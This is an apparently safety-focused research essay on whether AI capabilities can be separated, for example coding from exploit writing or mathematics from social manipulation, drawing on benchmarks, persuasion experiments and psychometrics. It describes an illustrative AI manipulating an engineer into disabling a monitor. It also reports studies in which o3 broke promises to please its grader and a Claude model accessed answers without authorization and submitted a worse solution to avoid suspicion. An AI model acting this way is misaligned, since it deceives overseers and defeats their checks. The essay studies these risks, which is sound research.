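The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 supports this explanation. Anthropic avoided training either model on cyber tasks and released them two months apart. Opus 5 more than doubled its predecessor's score on Frontier-Bench, a coding test, and wrote six times as many Firefox exploits. Anthropic attributes the improvement in hacking to the model becoming more capable in general.

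The AI Security Institute took a similar view of GPT-5.5, treating its hacking skill as a by-product of general progress. Models from two companies exceeded the institute's trend at about the same time, but this adds only a little to the evidence from the Opus models, because the same thing would have happened if both companies had trained on similar security exercises.

It is also unclear what counts as a "cyber task", which complicates the comparison. Repairing a memory error is ordinary software engineering, but practicing it teaches a model to recognize errors that an attacker could use. A developer could avoid everything labeled as cybersecurity and still give a model thousands of such exercises. If Opus 5 learned to find flaws this way, its training did include practice at part of hacking.

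This could also explain why the last stages lag. A programmer who finds the cause of a crash fixes it and moves on. Ordinary work gives them no reason to turn the crash into control of the machine, so practice at programming would teach a lot about the first stage and much less about the last. No published test of these models has checked this explanation directly.

### Did avoiding cyber tasks cause the gap?

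There is a reasonable case that leaving out this training made Opus 5 weaker at exploitation. Opus 5 was not weaker than Mythos 5 at everything. It beat every other model on Frontier-Bench, and on ARC-AGI 3, a test of solving unfamiliar problems, it scored three times as high as the next best. It matched or beat its rivals at coding but finished far fewer exploits, which is the uneven profile one would expect if its developer had left out practice at exploitation.

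However, an Opus model had the same weakness before Anthropic announced any policy about cyber training. In March, the company wrote that Opus 4.6 was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". Exploitation may be harder, so that models learn it later whatever their developers do. If so, Opus 5 had partly learned a skill that Mythos 5 had learned almost fully.

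Mythos Preview weakens the case even more. Anthropic said in April that it didn't explicitly train that model to hack either, but Mythos Preview wrote full exploits in 70.8% of Firefox trials, compared with 52.4% for Opus 5, and completed 12 exploits on OSS-Fuzz, compared with 4 for Opus 5. Opus 5 was slightly better at finding flaws and on ExploitBench. If Anthropic's statement is accurate, a model can become better than Opus 5 at finishing exploits without targeted training, and something other than cyber practice must explain at least part of the difference.

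The most obvious possible explanation is that Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are different classes of model. Anthropic sells Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5. Price is only a rough guide to a model's size or the computation it uses, but the gap suggests that Opus 5 and Mythos 5 differ in more than their training exercises. A larger model might be better at keeping track of the many steps in an exploit even if both had the same training data.

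Biology provides a rough check on this. Mythos 5 was also the stronger model for long, autonomous research projects in biology, where Anthropic announced no policy of avoiding training. Opus 5 may therefore be weaker at long, demanding work in general, which would fit the ExploitGym results, where it fell behind only when given more time. The results on simulated networks fit this explanation less well. Those attacks are also long, with a budget of 100 million tokens for each attempt, yet Opus 5 kept up with the Mythos models on them.

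General progress can make a model much better at hacking even when its developer avoids training it to hack, since Opus 5 improved so much under the same policy as Opus 4.8. The evidence is much weaker that the policy left Opus 5 worse at finishing exploits than it would otherwise have been. That is plausible, but the published scores can't show how large the effect was or rule out that it was close to zero.

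They are also weak evidence of what stronger measures would do, because avoiding tasks is much milder than filtering the training data. Anthropic's statements are about practice on tasks, and the system card mentions data cleaning only in general terms. Opus 5 presumably still read security textbooks, research papers and published accounts of attacks, and could have learned from them how exploits work without practicing. A filter that removed these texts might leave a larger gap at the last stages, where specialized knowledge probably matters most, though the model would still learn to find flaws from ordinary programming.

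To measure the effect of practice alone, a developer would have to train two copies of a model identically, except that only one practiced on cyber tasks, and then compare them on hacking and on everything else. It would also have to briefly train the unpracticed copy in exploitation afterwards. If that copy caught up after a few hundred exercises, the gap would offer little protection against anyone who had stolen the weights.

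## Could a model be strong at mathematics and weak at social manipulation?

Mathematics and social manipulation have much less in common than programming and hacking, which are hard to separate because they use the same methods on the same material. A proof's validity doesn't depend on what its reader wants or fears, and someone can manipulate others without knowing any algebra. If developers can make a capable model much stronger in one domain than in another, this should be one of the easier pairs to separate. The gap would also be useful, since manipulation could help an AI system escape human control.

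Social manipulation means getting people to believe or do something by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses. Most of the evidence is about ordinary persuasion, which uses many of the same skills and is easier to study.

### The parts of social manipulation

*NICE* (2026), a benchmark for language models, divides social intelligence into four categories and 11 dimensions. Five parts are enough for manipulation. Suppose an AI system is trying to get an engineer to switch off a program that monitors the system.

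| Part | In the example | What it mostly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of people | People who get many false alarms start to ignore them | Data about people |
| Inferring beliefs and wants | This engineer thinks the latest alert is false and wants to go home | Both |
| Persuasive writing | A short message gives plausible technical reasons for a shutdown | Human writing, and facts about the topic |
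| Deception | The message leaves out that the alert was real, and later messages fit the same story | General reasoning, with some knowledge of what the engineer will check |
| Planning over many exchanges | The system sends accurate warnings for a month first, so that the engineer trusts it | General reasoning |

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel. Psychologists usually test it with a story about a false belief. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves it to a box, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. Keeping track of who saw what is enough to answer, so the test takes little knowledge of human nature, though explaining why Anne moved the marble would take more.

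Mathematical training seems most likely to strengthen deception and planning, since both require keeping many facts consistent over many steps. Data filtering seems best suited to removing knowledge of people. A developer who used both might get a model that can keep a false story consistent for weeks but has little idea which story an engineer would believe.

### Proposals to keep people out of the model

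*Behaviorist genie*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's entry in Arbital's online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes an early proposal of this kind. A "genie" is an advanced AI that carries out limited tasks for a user. A behaviorist genie can't model minds in more detail than a short list of approved models allows. Yudkowsky compares it to the behaviorist psychologists of B. F. Skinner's day, who avoided talking about what went on inside people's heads. The genie would still understand physical objects and technology, which Yudkowsky thought might be enough for some achievements of great importance.

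He hoped the restriction would make it harder for the system to manipulate its programmers or redesign its own mind, and would keep it from building models of people so detailed that the models were themselves conscious.

Yudkowsky described two ways to build an AI that is strong at mathematics and weak at social manipulation. The first system would notice when a problem starts to involve minds and switch to an approved simple model. It would have to reliably detect every attempt to model a human, including attempts to model things that humans have partly shaped. The second system wouldn't improve itself, would run only on algorithms its designers understand, and would have carefully limited abilities. People could approve each new subject before the system studied it, although this would be a lot of work if it proposed one every second. Today's language models fit neither design, because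 they learn from human writing and nobody fully understands the algorithms they learn.

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) makes a broader case for developing AI that doesn't model people. Its main argument is that people can check such an AI's work more reliably. Suppose an AI designs a city's transport network and reviewers think the design looks good. If the AI knows nothing about people, the reviewers' approval is fairly strong evidence that the design is good. If it has learned what people approve of, it may have found a bad design that looks good to them.

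Some invented numbers show how large the difference could be. Say that half of all the designs a system might produce are good, and that reviewers approve 90% of the good ones. If they also approve 10% of the bad ones, an approved design has a 90% chance of being good. If the system has learned to please reviewers, so that they approve 80% of its bad designs, the chance falls to 53%:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.53

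Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exams instead of the subject. They also argue that modeling humans makes bugs more dangerous, because a system that understands people well differs only slightly in design from one that manipulates them, and a small error could turn the first into the second.

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed STEM AI, a way to train a model that is strong at mathematics but weak at social manipulation. Developers would train the model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which inspect a network's internal workings, to check that the model wasn't thinking about anything outside those problems.

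### Objections and replies

One objection is that a system like this would be less useful. People state most tasks vaguely and rely on the listener to know what they mean. If the system has no model of people, someone has to turn each task into an exact specification, and exact specifications tend to leave out things that people care about. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge this problem, writing that even if a system could prove any theorem or build anything atom by atom, it isn't obvious how to turn that ability into a good future.

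Hubinger also saw limited usefulness as a major weakness of STEM AI, but thought the system might be enough if the main benefit of advanced AI was new technology. This reply depends on what other developers do. A commenter on Yudkowsky's entry wrote that it would be shocking if people accepted such a large loss of ability for safety. The commenter also doubted the safety benefit, arguing that if an AI system is under control only until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it that will probably cause trouble in another way.

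Another objection is that technical material contains a lot of information about people. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever designed them. Scientific papers contain far more, because researchers use them to explain things to readers who may be confused, answer critics, thank funders and make weak results sound better than they are. Some sciences, such as psychology and economics, are also about people.

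Developers could reduce this leak by training on more formal material. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a computer-generated world would be much less likely to learn about people than one trained on human text and video. AlphaGeometry trained on computer-generated theorems, which contain almost nothing about people, but it solved only geometry problems. The small language models that do well across competition mathematics all started from broad pretraining. Developers may therefore have to choose between thoroughly excluding information about people and achieving broad mathematical ability, though nobody has shown that they must.

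A third difficulty is that inspecting and correcting a system's reasoning puts pressure on the system to learn what its inspectors want to see. Removing the inspectors would remove this pressure but might make the system less safe overall. Mathematics makes this choice unusually easy to avoid, because a proof checker can replace human feedback. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that some safety methods could likewise use a purely algorithmic source of feedback. Developers who keep rebuilding a system until its output looks right would still also be favoring versions that fool them, but Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker than training directly on human approval.

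### What makes a model persuasive?

These proposals all assume that manipulation depends heavily on understanding minds. The largest experiments on AI persuasion suggest that a less subtle ability matters more.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

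| Change | Effect on persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | +1.6 |
| A reward model picks the best of several replies (open models) | +2.3 |
| Fine-tuning on successful conversations (open models) | +0.3, could be chance |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be persuasive" | +2.3 |
| Information about the participant | +0.4 |

Post-training can affect a model's persuasiveness more than size does. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, which is more than the predicted gain from training with 100 times as much compute. The two versions were presumably about equal in size but had different post-training. Larger models were reliably more persuasive when the researchers had post-trained them all identically, but the effect of size was too small to distinguish from zero among models that companies had post-trained in their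 own ways.

Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The persuading model then wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, and the reward model chose one. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o, without changing Llama's weights. So even if a developer releases a model that is mediocre at persuasion, someone else could make it considerably more persuasive by adding a reward model.

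The models were most persuasive when prompted to use facts and evidence. Prompts based on psychological techniques, such as appealing to the participant's moral values, did worse than a simple request to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points in persuasion. Telling the model about the participant helped very little.

The extra claims were often less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was prompted to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The reward model lowered accuracy by 2.2 points in the open models. But false claims don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Accuracy probably falls because a model that makes many claims runs out of claims it can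 make reliably.

### Models against expert persuaders

Later experiments compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and earned more if they were more persuasive. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than that. None of the 275 people who argued against the AI systems in the first two studies had an estimated effect above the AI average.

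The debaters then practiced against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Debaters normally took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

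Across the groups of people and AI systems in these two studies, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. That figure comes from 13 group averages, and the speed limit was the only experimental change, so other differences between the groups may contribute. Participants were also poor at detecting falsehoods. Whether they felt their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

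These results make filtering psychology out of the training data look less promising. A model can apparently persuade people on policy by knowing a lot about the policy and writing quickly. A model trained only on mathematics would know few facts about immigration or taxes, so it might persuade badly, but a search tool could supply them. It is also concerning that the AI was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world when it was slowed down to remove its speed advantage. This suggests that speed accounts for its lead over them more than for its ability to match them.

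Facts may matter less when the aim is to get someone to act. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised donations by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers from a company that had worked for the charity for seven years raised them by 7 pence. The researchers had told the AI to explain what each donation achieves, and participants also rated it higher for getting them to make plans and commitments. These ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced.

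The AI's effect on political opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. These experiments involved short conversations between strangers, most of whom had no reason to be suspicious. A manipulator who works on one person for months would rely much more on planning and on knowledge of that person, and the experiments provide little evidence about either.

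### Does reasoning training teach a model about minds?

If training in mathematics made models much better at inferring what people believe and want, it would be hard to keep a model strong at mathematics but weak at social manipulation. The evidence is mixed, but most of it suggests that training in mathematics improves this ability only slightly.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares models that reason at length before answering with models that don't. The HiToM benchmark tests nested beliefs, such as what Anne thinks Sally thinks, up to four levels deep. ToMATO uses conversations, and ToMBench covers many kinds of mental state. Each cell gives the score without extended reasoning, then with it.

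| Models compared | HiToM (%) | ToMATO (%) | ToMBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o3 | 60.7, 74.7 | 82.2, 81.7 | 79.7, 81.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 69.4, 54.9 | 78.2, 74.9 | 76.3, 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off and on | 55.8, 48.1 | 70.5, 64.8 | 67.4, 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off and on | 58.6, 68.0 | 73.2, 71.4 | 75.4, 77.5 |

Reasoning helped on ToMBench, hurt on ToMATO, and had inconsistent effects on HiToM. The DeepSeek pair is the most relevant because R1 started from the same pretrained model as V3 and then had much more reinforcement learning on reasoning. Both models in each Qwen pair have the same weights, so those pairs test the effect of reasoning while answering, not the effect of training a model to reason.

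Gong and colleagues conclude that long reasoning hurts performance on difficult questions about minds, but part of the effect may come from their limit on response length. They capped responses at 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it, and R1's wrong answers on HiToM clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which is about 2,048 tokens. Many of these responses may have hit the limit before reaching an answer. When they made Qwen3-8B stop reasoning after 1,500 tokens and answer, its score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, as one would expect if unfinished answers were the problem.

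de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, found a clearer benefit. They gave models classic psychological tests, along with newly written stories that change a familiar test in ways that had confused older models. Reasoning models coped better with these changes. de Haan and colleagues attribute this to finding the right answer more reliably and not to a new kind of understanding, which resembles what other researchers found when they gave mathematics models many attempts at each problem. They caution that the models differed in too many ways for a fully controlled comparison.

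Even training directly on questions about minds may not teach a general skill. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on every combination of three sets of such questions. Scores on the trained sets rose sharply, in one case from 27% to 91.5%. On OpenToM, which was not used in training, the trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model.

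The gains are suspicious because a copy trained on beliefs nested one to three levels deep scored only 73.3% on one-level questions but 94.2% on four-level questions, which it had never seen and which should be the hardest. Sarangi and Salam infer that the copy had learned patterns in how a program generated the stories. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) had treated a similar gain on four-level questions as successful generalization. In that paper's experiment, training on questions about minds neither improved nor harmed performance on arithmetic word problems.

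Other kinds of social training seem to help with mathematics. *MARO* (2026) reports that training models on simulated social interaction raised their scores in mathematics and instruction following by about 2.5 to 3.3 points, and that more complex interactions helped more. This suggests that social interaction and mathematics share some procedures, such as planning several steps ahead. But the gain is small, which suggests that a mathematics model could perform well without the social training.

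Comparisons between finished models are less encouraging. *SocialGym* (2026) rates models by how well they play social games against each other. Overall ratings, and ratings in games where players hide their roles, correlated at 0.75 to 0.90 with scores on tests of general reasoning and theory of mind. The correlations were weaker for economic games. Hidden-role games are closer to manipulation than a theory-of-mind story about a marble is, because players have to deceive others and notice when others deceive them. But bigger training budgets may have raised both sets of scores, so the correlations don't show that a model that is strong at mathematics must also be good at deception.

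The models in Gong and colleagues' table already scored 56% to 82% without extended reasoning. They presumably learned most of this ability from the stories and conversations in their pretraining text. A developer who wanted a real gap between mathematical and social ability would therefore have to change pretraining, because leaving social tasks out of later training wouldn't remove what the model had already learned.

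### Can technical training teach a model to watch its evaluator?

Even when every task is technical, reinforcement learning may teach a model to work out what its grader checks, which is a socially relevant skill. This can benefit the model because it earns reward by satisfying the grader. On a programming task, for example, code that passes the tests earns full reward even if it doesn't do what the user asked.

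This is hard to measure, because a model that follows the grader and one that follows its developer behave identically whenever the grader and developer favor the same behavior. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore invented documents in which the two disagree, as described in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

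Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, on a task that required the tool. The measure is

grader gap = (promises broken when the grader rewards completion) − (promises broken when the grader rewards honesty)

The gap was 16 points (40% − 24%) for an early version of o3 and 78 points (87% − 9%) for a late version. Training had made the model's honesty depend heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' shorter account, reports the same pattern on a second test, which tempts the model to falsify records.

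The tests also used harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions of the model sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law, though the strength of this trend varied between tests. The model's choices changed much less over training when the documents set two of these other authorities against each other, so it hadn't just become more obedient to whatever it had read.

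Technical training could plausibly produce this tendency, but the experiment doesn't show that technical tasks are the cause. Højmark and colleagues don't compare o3 with a copy that was trained differently, and they chose coding tests partly because they expected the effect to be strongest there. They also measured what the model tends to do, not how well it can deceive someone who is paying attention.

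Attending to a grader is still only a small part of manipulation, and a program that runs tests has no beliefs or feelings to exploit. The concern is that a model that learns to attend to graders will do the same with human evaluators. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's testing in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers. It then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model was predicting how a person would react, even though the task was technical.

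That model had learned about people from its pretraining text. One trained only on mathematics would know much less about who might be checking its work. The type of grader probably matters too. A sound proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so a model gains little by studying it. Incomplete software tests and graders that imitate human judgment, however, reward a model for finding out what they miss. Developers who wanted a model that was good at mathematics but had little tendency to study its evaluators would have a good reason to prefer formal proofs.

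### The experiment that nobody has run

No published project appears to have trained a capable language model to be strong at mathematics and weak at social manipulation and then measured both. The nearest evidence comes from post-training experiments by Yin and colleagues, in which models with almost the same scores in mathematics and code ranged from 64.2 to 79.4 on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests. Developers can evidently change how good a model's answers seem without much changing its mathematical ability. But all of those models had the same pretraining, and answering requests well is very different from manipulating people.

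A proper test would need several models of the same size, pretrained on the same number of tokens:

| Model | Pretraining text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Everything |
| People removed | No fiction, conversation, biography, politics, marketing or psychology |
| Random removal | As much text removed as in the previous model, but chosen at random |
| Formal only | Code, formal proofs and computer-generated problems |

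The random removal shows whether any loss comes from the missing subject or from less varied text. Every model would then get the same short training in following instructions, because a model that can't hold a conversation would fail a persuasion test even if it understood people. This training would contain as little about people as possible. After that, one copy of each model would train on mathematics with a proof checker, and another would also train on human preferences.

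Researchers would test mathematics with new problems and theory of mind with open-ended questions about newly written stories. They would measure persuasion in conversations with people, with and without a page of relevant facts in the model's prompt. If the model became persuasive as soon as it had the facts, it had lacked information about the topic, not the ability to persuade. Hidden-role games and negotiations over several days would test deception and planning. Højmark and colleagues' method could show whether rewarding the model with a proof checker made it less attentive to graders than other rewards did.

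The human part would be affordable. With the usual statistical standards (80% power at the 5% level), the number of people each model needs is about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (spread of opinions)² / (difference to detect)²

If final opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for people's initial opinions, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 700 people per model, or 5,600 for all eight copies. Pretraining would cost far more than recruiting them. Llama 3.1 8B, which moved opinions by about 6 points without a reward model, was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. A much smaller or less trained model might be too weak at both skills to show a gap.

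Researchers would also have to test how easily the gap could be closed. They could take the model trained without data about people, fine-tune it on a few thousand conversations or have a reward model choose among its replies, and measure how quickly its persuasion scores reached those of the ordinary model. Even if the weakness disappeared in an afternoon, it might still protect against manipulation by the model itself, as long as the model couldn't get the missing training on its own.

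## How good is the comparison with gifted human specialists?

An AI that is excellent at mathematics and poor at manipulation sounds plausible partly because most of us can think of a brilliant mathematician who misreads conversations, offends colleagues without noticing and can't persuade people. If someone can prove deep theorems without being good at handling people, then proving theorems doesn't require that skill.

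This argument is stronger than it may look, because it needs only one real case and it concerns a general learner. The awkward mathematician can read a newspaper, plan a journey and take up a new field, which a chess program can't do, and a developer would be glad to have an AI with that profile. But one case only shows that the profile is possible. To judge how easily a developer could produce it, we need to know how common the profile is among people and whether its causes have an equivalent in AI training.

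### Do mathematical and social ability go together?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call this the positive manifold, and it led Spearman to propose a general factor, g. Bryan and Mayer (2021), in *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?*, put the usual correlations between different abilities at about 0.3 to 0.5, well below the 1.0 expected if they were a single ability. Much of the field now uses a hierarchy with g at the top and 10 to 15 broad abilities below it. Psychologists still disagree about whether g causes test scores or, as Thomson thought, is a by-product of tests that draw on overlapping processes.

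Bryan and Mayer wanted to know whether abilities to do with people form a group of their own. They combined 87 studies, covering about 24,600 participants. They included only tests with right and wrong answers, such as naming the emotion in a face, and left out questionnaires in which people rate themselves.

| Abilities compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Two that concern things (mathematics, spatial reasoning, abstract patterns) | 0.74 |
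| Two that concern people | 0.43 |
| One of each | 0.29 |
| Mathematics and emotional intelligence | 0.24 |
| Mathematics and social intelligence | 0.22 |

These figures are corrected for measurement error, so they estimate the results of perfectly consistent tests. Mathematical ability seems to predict ability with people only weakly, which supports the comparison with gifted human specialists.

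The tests are a weak point, though. Social and emotional intelligence correlated with each other at only 0.23, so "ability with people" may not be one thing. In 58 of the studies, the participants were university students, already selected for ability, which usually lowers correlations. Other estimates vary widely. *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2*, which presents a new version of a standard test, predicts that emotional intelligence will correlate at around 0.6 with other broad abilities after correction for error. *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents*, a review of research on gifted children, cites a study that found a correlation of only 0.04 between emotional intelligence and mathematics achievement. *Can only intelligent children do mind reading* (Rajkumar, Yovan and colleagues, 2008) found no significant relation between general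 intelligence and theory of mind, but tested only 105 children.

Language may explain much of the connection that does exist. In *The Relationship between Theory of Mind and Intelligence*, Navarro, Goring and Conway (2021) analyzed 278 American students who had taken a college admissions exam and two theory-of-mind tests. One test shows photographs of eyes and asks what the person feels, and the other asks about stories in which somebody may have said something tactless. A general factor drawn from the exam's three sections correlated with theory of mind at 0.57. But the mathematics section alone correlated with the two tests at only 0.20 and 0.24, compared with 0.28 to 0.33 for English and reading. Dropping mathematics from the analysis did not change the overall relation.

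This is a problem for applying the comparison to language models. The stereotypical specialist is much better with symbols than with words, whereas a language model learns mathematics from text, along with everything else people write about. Its closest human counterpart would be someone extremely well read, and well-read people tend to do better on these tests.

### How rare is the awkward genius?

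A correlation can be turned into a probability if we assume that both abilities follow normal distributions, the familiar bell curves, and that the same correlation holds at every level. Take people whose mathematical ability is z standard deviations above average. If the two abilities correlate at r, the social ability of these people averages r × z standard deviations above the general average, with a spread of √(1 − r²). The chance that one of them is below average socially is then

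chance = Φ(−r × z / √(1 − r²))

where Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given value.

About one person in 740 reaches three standard deviations above average in mathematics. If mathematical ability and social reasoning have a correlation of 0.5, people at that level average 1.5 standard deviations above the population average in social reasoning. Their scores vary around that point with a standard deviation of 0.87, so about 4% of them fall below the population average. With a correlation of 0.3, about 17% do. The last column of the table gives the share with a more serious weakness, social ability at least one standard deviation below average, which puts a person in the bottom sixth of the population.

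| Correlation | Average social ability (standard deviations above the norm) | Chance of being below average | Chance of being in the bottom sixth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.1 | 45% | 13% |
| 0.24 | 0.7 | 23% | 4% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 17% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4% | 0.2% |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 1% | 0.02% |

At a correlation of 0.3, the typical person in this group is better with people than 82% of the population, but their social skill is still more than two standard deviations below their mathematical skill. It is therefore normal for excellent mathematicians to have uneven skills, but unusual for them to be weak with people by the general public's standards. Unevenness is easily mistaken for weakness, because friends and colleagues notice the gap between a person's skills more readily than they compare that person with the public.

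The example's assumptions are least safe at the very high scores it relies on. Test makers usually scale scores to fit a bell curve, and few studies include enough people with such high scores to check whether the correlation holds for them.

Even a small percentage produces many anecdotes. A country of 60 million people has about 81,000 who are this good at mathematics. With a correlation of 0.3, about 14,000 of them would be below average socially and about 1,900 would be in the bottom sixth.

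Fame distorts our impression of gifted people. Suppose that people become famous if they are in the top 1% for either mathematics or social skill, and that the two abilities are unrelated. About 2% of people would be famous, almost all of them for one ability alone. Someone who looked only at famous people would see mathematicians with ordinary social skills and politicians with exceptional ones, and might conclude that mathematical talent impairs social skill. Biographers add to the distortion by favoring eccentric geniuses, who make better stories than pleasant ones.

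*From Terman to today* (Lubinski, 2016), a review of a century of research on gifted children, reports that psychologists soon abandoned the stereotype of them as weak and emotionally unstable. *What Happened to the Participants of the Math Olympiad 1971?*, a follow-up of the winning Hungarian team, describes the newer view that gifted people are highly effective and resilient. However, resilience isn't the same as skill at persuading others, so this evidence doesn't test whether gifted people lack that skill, which is the part of the stereotype that matters most here.

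### Do abilities separate at the top?

The worked example would understate the number of awkward geniuses if abilities were less correlated in highly able people. Spearman suggested this in 1927, and psychologists call it his law of diminishing returns. One possible reason is that a weakness in a basic process, such as holding information in mind, lowers all of a person's scores, while the scores of people without such a weakness can vary more between subjects.

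Most reviews support Spearman. Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, combined 408 studies from a hundred years of research and found that correlations between cognitive abilities fall as ability rises. *Differentiation Hypotheses of Intelligence* (2022) reached the same conclusion from 51 studies with 264,300 participants. *The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan* (2025) found the effect at all ages in German data on 4,129 people, with a particularly large effect in young adults. Petrova (2026) writes in *Why a single IQ score may not capture your true brainpower* that the effect grows sharply between the middle teens and the late twenties, when people specialize in their studies and work.

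*Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* describes a study of 10,535 Irish schoolchildren that gives an idea of how much weaker the correlations between abilities are among high scorers. Researchers divided the children by their verbal reasoning scores and analyzed seven other tests. The first principal component explained 43.6% of the variance among the low scorers and 36.2% among the high scorers, which corresponds to average correlations of about 0.34 and 0.26. In the worked example, a drop of that size would raise the chance that a genius has below-average social ability from 14% to 21%.

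Some researchers doubt that the effect is real. *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood* (Arden and Plomin, 2007) reports on British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10. The first component was larger in the less able group at each age, but most of the differences were not statistically significant.

A test with too few hard questions can also create the pattern by itself, as happens with old AI benchmarks. Korneev, Krichevets and colleagues (*Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection*, 2021) built three artificial datasets, only one of which contained a genuine effect, and found that a modern statistical method couldn't clearly tell them apart. Sorjonen and Melin (*Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, 2020) showed by simulation that illness or low motivation can have a similar result. Children who are ill on the day of the test do badly on everything,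 so they end up among the low scorers and make that group's scores on different tasks rise and fall together.

I therefore think the effect is probably real and fairly small. None of these studies shows that abilities become independent at the highest levels of ability, and they mostly compare people in the ordinary range on tests of academic abilities.

### Tilt

The best evidence on very able people comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* describes it as a planned 50-year study of more than 5,000 talented young people, founded in 1971. Most of them took the SAT, an American college admissions exam, at about age 12 or 13. An exam meant for much older students can separate children who would all get nearly full marks on a test for their own age. This matters because more than a third of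 the whole range of ability lies within the top 1%, as Lubinski and Benbow (2021) report in *Intellectual Precocity*.

The researchers calculated two numbers for each child:

level = mathematics score + verbal score

tilt = mathematics score − verbal score

Park (2007), in *Contrasting intellectual patterns predict creativity in the arts and sciences*, followed 2,409 of these children for more than 25 years. Level helped to predict how much they achieved in creative work, and tilt helped to predict the field they achieved it in. *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* reports that a tilt toward mathematics predicted science degrees, patents and engineering jobs, while a tilt toward language predicted humanities degrees, books and jobs in journalism.

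So the pattern of a gifted person's abilities has consequences, even within the top 1%. But a tilt is a difference between two scores, and both can be high. *Exploring the Relationship between Cognitive Ability Tilt and Job Performance* compares someone who scores 800 in mathematics and 600 in language with someone who scores 500 and 300. Both have a tilt of 200, but the first person scores higher in their weaker subject than the second does in their stronger one. A 13-year-old with the higher pair of scores would beat most 17-year-olds in language. A developer who wants a model to be too poor at manipulation to do harm needs a low score in manipulation, which a large tilt doesn't guarantee. Verbal scores also don't measure social skill, so the study provides little direct evidence about the awkward mathematician.

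### Savants

Savant syndrome is the clearest case of a large gap between one person's abilities. *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* describes people who have a developmental condition and a talent far above their general level of ability. In rare cases the talent exceeds anything found in the general population. The artist Stephen Wiltshire, who is autistic, draws highly detailed cityscapes from memory.

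About half of people with savant syndrome are autistic, and 10 to 30% of autistic people have exceptional abilities, according to *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences*. Meilleur, Jelenic and Mottron (2014) point out in *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism* that reports of these talents depend on how researchers define them, which partly explains the wide range.

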